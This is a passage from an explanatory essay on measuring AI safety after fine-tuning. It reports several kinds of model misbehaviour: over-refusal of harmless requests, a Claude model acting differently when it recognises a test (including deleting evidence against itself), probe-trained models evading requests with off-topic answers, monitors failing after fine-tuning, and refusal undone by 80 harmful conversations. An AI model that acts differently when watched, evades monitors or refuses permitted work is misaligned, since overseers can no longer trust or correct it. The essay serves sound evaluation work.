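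Epifantsev and colleagues also turned off the ten attention heads that most promoted the answer letters. In Llama, this raised the probability of a refusal word from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while turning off random heads in the same layers had little effect. Competition from the answer letters therefore explains some of the suppression of refusal in Llama, but most of it remained. The same test did not restore refusal in Qwen.

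Requiring the model to answer with a letter helps when measuring knowledge. Models rarely refuse in this format even before fine-tuning, so a higher multiple-choice score afterwards is more likely to reflect better knowledge or exam technique than fewer refusals. But the score is no evidence about whether the model would refuse the same question if a user asked it in the ordinary way. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting results for both formats. They cite work by Gringras in which switching formats changed safety scores on identical items by 5 to 20 percentage points.

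### What a test should record

A test can avoid the mistake in the example by recording separately whether the model answered and whether the answer was right. Accuracy on answered questions alone is still not enough to measure a change in knowledge, because the set of answered questions changes. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of the easy half of a test and 40% of the hard half, but refuses the whole hard half. It scores 40% overall and 80% on the questions it answers. If it stops refusing but gains no knowledge, its overall score rises to 60% and its accuracy on answered questions falls to 60%.

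Comparing the two versions only on questions that both answered gives 80% for each, which is correct. In the WMDP experiment, accuracy hardly depended on whether a model tended to refuse a question, so this correction would have been small. It may be larger for other subjects or models.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the models trained against regularly updated harmfulness probes gave many replies that were neither refusals nor usable answers. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama 3 8B model, whose refusal direction had been removed before this training, said that a "bomb" is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies offered a program that contained only placeholders, or broke down into repeated words. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the selected models' replies to harmful requests.

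A test that searches for phrases like "I cannot" would show that these models had almost no refusal left, although few of their replies were harmful. A test that looks only for harmful content would count a broken reply as a success. Tests therefore need to sort replies into at least four outcomes: refused, right, wrong and unusable. Open questions also need several samples each, since the same model can refuse a question on one attempt and answer it on the next.

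### Safety has to be measured again after each fine-tune

Safety test results apply only to the version of the weights that was tested. As the earlier experiments showed, fine-tuning on harmless data can raise the attack success rate severalfold while scores on the new task look normal. A developer who fine-tunes a model, even on recipes or support transcripts, therefore has to repeat the safety tests, including the jailbreak tests.

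Those tests should include harmless requests that look suspicious, since the Mistral 7B with the lowest attack success rate in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments refused two thirds of them. Counting refusals may not be enough here either, because a model that avoids harm by changing the subject could do the same with a harmless question. The probe-trained models refused at most 6% of 250 harmless test questions, close to the rate before training, but that figure might leave out questions they avoided this way.

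Checking that the refusal direction is unchanged can't replace these tests, because two of the same study's Mistral models had nearly identical directions but very different attack success rates. The check is useful as an additional test, since it takes little effort and a change in the direction is a warning sign.

The same applies to a probe that a developer uses as a monitor. Fine-tuning can shift all its scores until harmful answers fall below the alarm threshold, so the developer should refit the probe, or at least reset the threshold, using labelled answers from the new model. The choice of answers also matters, because a probe can do very well on familiar data and still miss much of what it is meant to detect. Before any fine-tuning, a probe for dishonesty in Qwen3 14B, fitted on one dataset, had an AUROC of 0.99 on new examples from that dataset but 0.73 on a different test of honesty.

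### What comparing models can find

Tests cover only the risks that someone has thought of. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) proposes to look for other risks with the dedicated-feature crosscoder, the method described earlier that reserves some features for each of two models. The word “diff” comes from programs that show software engineers which lines of code have changed, so they don't have to reread the rest.

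Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Qwen3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B and found a feature exclusive to Qwen that represented the views of the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do, and strengthening it produced strongly pro-government statements. A standard set of harmful requests would not reveal this kind of refusal. Strengthening a feature exclusive to Llama produced claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so it may contribute little to Llama's ordinary answers.

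The search found the Qwen feature in all five runs and the Llama feature in four of five. A similar feature appeared in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B, so this is weaker confirmation than a match between unrelated models would be. A standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Chinese feature, while the new design found several more specific ones.

Anthropic acknowledges that one comparison can produce thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may correspond to meaningful risks. The method also can't show whether the developer intended a feature or it arose by accident from the training data. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not applied it to frontier models. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept more false alarms because they consider missing a feature worse, but someone still has to check each alarm by reading examples and steering the model.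 The method is also poorly suited to finding a weakened refusal feature.

### Features that grew during Claude's training

Comparing two stages of the same model is a better way to find features that have grown or shrunk. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, describes such a comparison. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a partly post-trained version and checked that it also worked on other versions. They then compared an early stage of post-training with the finished model and ranked features by how much their average activation had increased.

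One set of prompts was made up of artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The feature that grew most on these prompts responds to fake or suspicious content. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also grew. Anthropic concludes that the model's internal recognition of tests became stronger, and suspects that the ability existed early on and mainly became more prominent.

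The feature with the second-largest increase in activity was for refusals and cautious replies, and the one with the fifth-largest was for requests for harmful instructions. The researchers measured activity only on the prompts here, so these increases occurred before the model had written anything. This fits the finding from Gemma 2 2B that post-training makes existing features more active on requests a model should refuse. The evidence is limited because the card ranks the increases without giving their sizes, and an automated system named most of the features. The features changed very little on ordinary text like that used in pre-training.

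To see whether recognising a test affects behaviour, the researchers steered the finished model away from these features and related directions. Without steering, it called the scenario a test more than 80% of the time and misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios. With steering, it mentioned tests less often, and for some directions it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios. Steering with ten random features at the same strength caused no misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios without steering.

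Anthropic infers that recognising tests explains some but not all of the improvement over earlier models. The effect of steering varied a lot between tests. Misbehaviour rose to only a few percent on a test about sabotaging research and stayed at zero on one about financial crime. The researchers also chose the steering strengths by trial and error, and the features only weakly predicted which unsteered attempts would involve misbehaviour.

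The result adds another way to misread a safety score after fine-tuning. A model may score better because it refuses more reliably, or because it more often notices that it is being tested. Fine-tuning could also make a model worse at noticing, which would lower its score even if its behaviour in real use had not changed. Realistic test prompts reduce both problems.

Anthropic has done similar work on later Claude models. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on how post-training affected what it calls transgressive actions, and an analysis of the features involved. The June card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour by then, but considers the trend worth watching.

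### How far to trust the tools

Newer tools try to turn activations directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. A description that leaves out important information leads to a poor reconstruction, so training should make the descriptions more informative. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it.

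That training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. Descriptions of a fine-tuned model would need similar checks, and the two copies might also need retraining because fine-tuning changes the activations.

Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more priority to work of this kind. The team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how networks work, but has moved towards research that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

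Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It seems right to treat model comparisons after fine-tuning the same way. They can suggest what to test and may explain a bad result, but finding no worrying feature is weak evidence of safety.

### Why a cheap repair may not last

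Fine-tuning often leaves intact much of what a model needs to refuse, so restoring refusal can take little effort. Developers can also prevent much of the loss of refusal by replaying safety examples during fine-tuning or adding a penalty such as ProCon or RefusalGuard.

But a repair restores behaviour only in the current version of the model. Fine-tuning the model again on ordinary task data can cause the same loss, perhaps more easily if the repair was a small change to the weights.

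The researchers behind the probe-trained models tested how durable their own method was. They took versions of the edited Llama 3 8B that they had made safer with a set of 16 nonlinear probes, and fine-tuned each with LoRA on 400 conversations. In some runs all the conversations were harmless, and in others a share was harmful. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers to 40 harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, alongside Meta's ordinary chat model:

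| Model | Before | Harmless data only | 20% harmful | 60% harmful | 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Edited Llama, probes updated during training | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Edited Llama, probes refitted from scratch | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Fine-tuning on harmless conversations alone removed nearly all the safety that probe training had added. It returned the edited Llama roughly to its score before probe training, which was 0.76 under a slightly different version of the judge. Two versions trained with a single probe also lost their safety, while the ordinary chat model barely changed.

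The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the safety training was a small addition to a model that lacked refusal, and that further training overrode it. If so, the fragility may have little to do with probes. The ordinary chat model had been through Meta's full post-training, while the probe training lasted at most 50 steps. A fairer comparison would give the edited model similarly brief ordinary refusal training and then the same 400 conversations.

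The probe-trained model had done well on other robustness tests. When an attacker wrote the opening words of its reply, its harmfulness score was 0.07, compared with 0.59 for the ordinary chat model. Editing its weights to remove a refusal direction again also made little difference. Resistance to prompt attacks, or to one kind of weight edit, evidently doesn't predict resistance to further training, so a developer who claims a defence is durable has to test it by fine-tuning the model.

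The ordinary chat model's stability also has limits. Training on the 400 conversations was a short LoRA run. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, it lost much of its refusal only in a longer run.

### Who controls the next round of training

The usefulness of a defence depends on who fine-tunes the model next and why. A hospital that adapts a chat model to its own notes wants to keep refusal, and its main risk is failing to notice that refusal has weakened. It can replay a few hundred safety examples during fine-tuning, including harmless requests that look suspicious, and then compare the new model with the old one on the tests described above. If refusal has dropped, it can repair the model or go back to an earlier checkpoint. The defence only has to protect against accidental damage, and the hospital can reapply it each time it fine-tunes the model.

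With a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies the data, and the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. Some customers may want to remove refusal. Screening their data for harmful content won't catch every problem, because harmless examples can also weaken refusal. But the provider can add its own safety examples, test the model before anyone uses it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. A model with a backdoor might pass ordinary tests, so it is also useful to compare its weights or activations with those of the original model.

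A developer loses these controls once it releases a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out the safety examples and the monitor, and in the experiment above, fine-tuning on a dataset with 80 harmful conversations was enough to undo Llama 3 8B's refusal behavior. The easy repairs are still useful, but only for users who want a safe model.

A decision to release weights should therefore rest on what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. A score that mixes knowledge with refusal would understate that ability, which is another reason to measure the two separately. Training a model to forget a hazardous subject may not remove the knowledge, since Zhong and Raghunathan recovered much of the biology knowledge that one such model appeared to have lost.
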